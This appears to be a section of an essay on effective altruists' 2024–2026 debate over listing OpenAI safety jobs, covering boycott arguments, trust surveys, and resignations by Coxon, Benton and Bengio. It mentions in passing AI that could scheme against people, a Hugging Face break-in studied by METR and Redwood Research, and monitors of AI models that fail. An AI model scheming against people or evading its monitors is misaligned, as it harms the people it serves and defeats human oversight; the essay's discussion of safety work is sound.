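Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, wanted 80,000 Hours to use much blunter language. He suggested telling applicants that working at OpenAI was like working at a large tobacco company in the hope of making cigarettes less harmful. He argued that people treated 80,000 Hours like a rating agency, which is useless if it cannot give bad ratings. Many people, he said, had trusted what effective altruists said about Sam Bankman-Fried, with terrible results.

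Owen Cotton-Barratt preferred courteous wording but doubted that any warning would be enough, since casual readers would take a listing as approval of the employer. He proposed two lists, one for organisations that 80,000 Hours was happy to endorse and another for jobs that might do good at any organisation. That would have been clearer than a note, but the charity would have had to say publicly which companies it did not endorse.

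By March 2026, 80,000 Hours was telling visitors that it was "only confident in recommending OpenAI roles working on safety and security issues". Barnes took a similar position in 2024. *Should you work at a frontier AI company?* (Koehler, 2024) had said that events since mid-2023 had made the charity more concerned about such jobs, and gave its overall view as "it's complicated".

Other sites also listed OpenAI's safety vacancies. In June 2026, the Effective Altruism Opportunities Board's *Researcher, Alignment Science* advertised a research job at OpenAI. In November, the board's *Researcher, Recursive Self-Improvement Safety* displayed three more. The board takes most of its listings from 80,000 Hours and another careers group, Probably Good. It described the self-improvement job as offering "direct high impact on an important cause", with no note about the company's record.

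The change in conduct was therefore limited. 80,000 Hours stopped helping OpenAI fill most of its jobs but kept helping with the ones it thought might make the company safer.

### Would a worse candidate take the job?

The usual objection to a boycott is that OpenAI will fill every vacancy anyway. If someone worried about AI risk turns down a safety job, the company will hire someone less worried. The effect of taking the job is then only the difference between what the two people would do in it.

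Arnold accepted part of this. He expected the harm from one more recruit to be close to zero, because someone else would otherwise do similar work. The objection also weakens the case for listing the jobs, because if the next candidate is nearly as good, the applicant who takes the job adds little safety either. A careful employee makes a large difference only when their caution changes the work, for example when they object to a launch or test for something others would ignore. OpenAI refused requests for compute from the Superalignment team, which suggests that even senior people found this difficult.

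Another participant in the 80,000 Hours discussion, who posts as Elizabeth, asked who would learn about these positions only from the job board. OpenAI is so famous that any researcher able to improve its safety has surely heard of it. The job board was more likely to persuade somebody who was hesitating, by lending OpenAI the charity's good reputation. Jeff Kaufman, who defended listing good jobs at bad organisations, agreed that listing OpenAI's safety jobs had little value, though he also saw little harm in it.

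People also disagreed about how much of OpenAI's safety work helped to prevent a catastrophe. In a parallel discussion on LessWrong, one participant thought a job that OpenAI called a safety job had only a 25 percent chance of doing more to prevent a catastrophe than to cause one. Another thought this too dismissive, because OpenAI had recently published work on how people can supervise models more capable than themselves, and had generally let researchers hired for such work do it. A third described a friend who had concluded, after much thought, that their work at OpenAI was good for alignment. A few months after quitting, the friend was aghast at concerns they had once dismissed. One story doesn't establish how common such changes of mind are, but it is a reason for people to decide before they join what would make them leave.

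The objection is weakest when many people refuse together. A company can quickly replace one alignment researcher, but it would struggle to replace most of a small field. In November 2023, OpenAI's staff showed how powerful a collective threat could be.

### Surveys of trust

It is hard to say how many safety researchers distrust OpenAI, because the available surveys measured other things. 80,000 Hours' *Should you work at a frontier AI company?* (2023) draws on three surveys of people the charity considered experts. The first asked whether readers should be open to jobs that advance AI capabilities, and the others followed up on it. The charity chose the respondents, and a respondent could approve of a safety job at OpenAI without trusting any of the company's leaders.

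*Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'* (Nolan, 2026) reports the results of a 2022 survey of machine learning researchers by the research group AI Impacts. The typical respondent put the chance that AI would cause human extinction or something similarly severe at 5 percent, or 10 percent when the question was specifically about losing control of advanced AI. Most respondents did not work on safety, and their answers were not about OpenAI in particular.

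Petitions and forum votes are no better as measures of opinion. In July 2026, more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies called for tools to slow the automated development of AI. But they were asking for a policy, and nobody knows how many of their colleagues read the letter and disagreed. Arnold's post received 266 points on the Effective Altruism Forum and Barnes's first reply received 97, but readers may have approved of both, and people without strong opinions tend not to vote.

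None of this is a sound measure of trust in OpenAI. A useful poll would need a defined list of safety researchers and a high response rate, including from people who still work at the company. It would need separate questions on whether OpenAI's leaders tell the truth, whether they keep commitments and whether the company's safety work is good, since someone like Mira Murati could give a very different answer to each. It would also need the same questions about Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Without that comparison, a low score could reflect distrust of every company racing to build AGI.

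### Coxon, Bengio and distrust of every company

The comparison mattered more in the autumn of 2026, when the most prominent resignation came from Anthropic. Jacob Coxon had spent three years researching how to train AI models, first at OpenAI and then at Anthropic. On September 7 he announced on X that he had resigned and wrote, "Neither company is acting responsibly." His post received 159 million views, according to *The AI safety vibe shift* (Newton, 2026). *Anthropic Researcher's Resignation Propels AI Risk into the Public Eye* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026), published in the Center for AI Safety's newsletter, credited the surge of public attention both to Coxon and to the heads of AI companies, who were calling for a slowdown themselves.

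Coxon wrote that OpenAI's staff "have not deeply internalized the civilizational stakes". He thought Anthropic's staff understood the risks well but were "locked in a race to get there first" because they believed no competitor would behave as responsibly. It is not obvious which failing is worse. Learning more about a danger might persuade people who underestimate it to slow down, but probably not people who already understand it and have found a reason to continue.

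Two Anthropic employees publicly supported Coxon while keeping their jobs, Nolan reported. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's alignment research, wrote that the company did not yet have a plan to align superintelligence. Samuel Marks wrote that developers kept building because of commercial pressure and fear of "less responsible" competitors. The day after Coxon's post, OpenAI gave further evidence of a race when it told reporters that it had begun training a model significantly more powerful than GPT-6 Astra. The training had started on August 28, two days after METR and Redwood Research published their findings on the break-in at Hugging Face.

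Joe Benton published *Why I left Anthropic’s safety team to hold AI companies accountable* (2026) two weeks after leaving. "This is not about one particular company," he wrote. Anthropic had not had an incident as serious as the Hugging Face attack, but he thought this was partly luck, because competition pushes every leading company to spend too little on safety. He was about to join METR.

On October 8, a week after the press reported that OpenAI had fired three safety researchers, Yoshua Bengio published *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies* (2026), addressed to the researchers he had trained and those who had built on his work. He said that company safety teams were not slowing the race enough, and that their work sometimes conflicted with the goal of making the next model easier to ship. He rejected the claim that each company had to win because only it would use the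 technology morally, and the similar claim that the United States has to build self-improving AI before China does.

Bengio admitted that there were "real reasons to continue" working at the companies, above all access to information and resources that outsiders lack. He did not condemn those who stayed, and compared their position with his own past, when he had believed what he needed to believe to keep doing work he loved. He was also recruiting for LawZero, the nonprofit he had founded in Montreal to build AI that would not scheme against people. Canada and Germany had just committed more than $200 million to it, and he wrote that it needed time and staff. His recruiting doesn't undermine his argument, but he was offering safety researchers another place to work, which many of them had lacked in 2017.

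These statements add little to the specific case against OpenAI. The complaints about Altman, the exit agreements and the missing compute concern OpenAI's leaders and their promises, so someone persuaded only by them could reasonably move to Anthropic, as Jan Leike did. Coxon, Benton and Bengio's argument about competition applies to Anthropic too, and would apply to OpenAI even if Altman had been candid and kept every promise.

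Arnold wrote in 2024 that he would rather 80,000 Hours stopped advertising jobs at Anthropic as well as OpenAI, but that the case was less clear for Anthropic. Other members of the community moved closer to Anthropic as they lost faith in OpenAI. Karnofsky joined it in 2025, as did Joe Carlsmith, who had spent almost seven years at Open Philanthropy. In *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, Carlsmith (2025) said he would help design the character of its chatbot, Claude. These moves also gave the community new ties to OpenAI's chief competitor, which complicates their use as evidence against OpenAI. Williams (2026) argued in *Effective Altruism is Too Tied to the AI Industry to Stop It* that the movement's closeness to AI companies was the problem, and that other people should lead the opposition to them.

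### From boycott to cooperation without trust

By the end of 2026, people who agreed that OpenAI had lost the benefit of the doubt still treated it in very different ways.

- Some wanted nothing to do with any leading AI company. The forum post *Why I think it's net harmful to do technical safety research* argued that safety advisers should not support OpenAI or Anthropic at all, and complained that applicants got no warning about either company's past behaviour.
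- Arnold wanted to withdraw free help from OpenAI in particular while continuing to talk to it.
- 80,000 Hours sent applicants to selected jobs and warned them about the company.
- Some employees stayed and pushed for change. In 80,000 Hours' *What should you do next?*, the charity told staff of leading AI companies that their influence "may disappear soon" and urged them to use it. It gave the example of OpenAI employees whose objections to the company's political activities had led it to make new commitments. It also named people who had put their experience to use elsewhere, including Jade Leung, once OpenAI's head of governance and now chief technology officer of the British government's AI Security Institute.
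- METR, Apollo Research and Transluce worked with OpenAI under written terms that did not require them to believe what it told them.

Arnold had described the last approach in 2024. He wrote that the most he hoped for if Altman stayed was an arm's-length negotiation in which both sides knew they could not really trust each other but could still make specific deals. Such a deal works only if outsiders can tell when OpenAI breaks it. The promise of computing power was too vague for that. The assessors' agreements come closer to meeting this condition, because Apollo and Transluce can tell readers when OpenAI has limited what they could see or publish.

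A boycott can also conflict with this kind of cooperation. The assessors need employees who understand the models, notice when a monitor fails and are willing to say so. If the most worried staff all followed Bengio's advice, METR and LawZero might gain some excellent researchers, but the assessors working inside OpenAI's offices would have fewer people there to ask.
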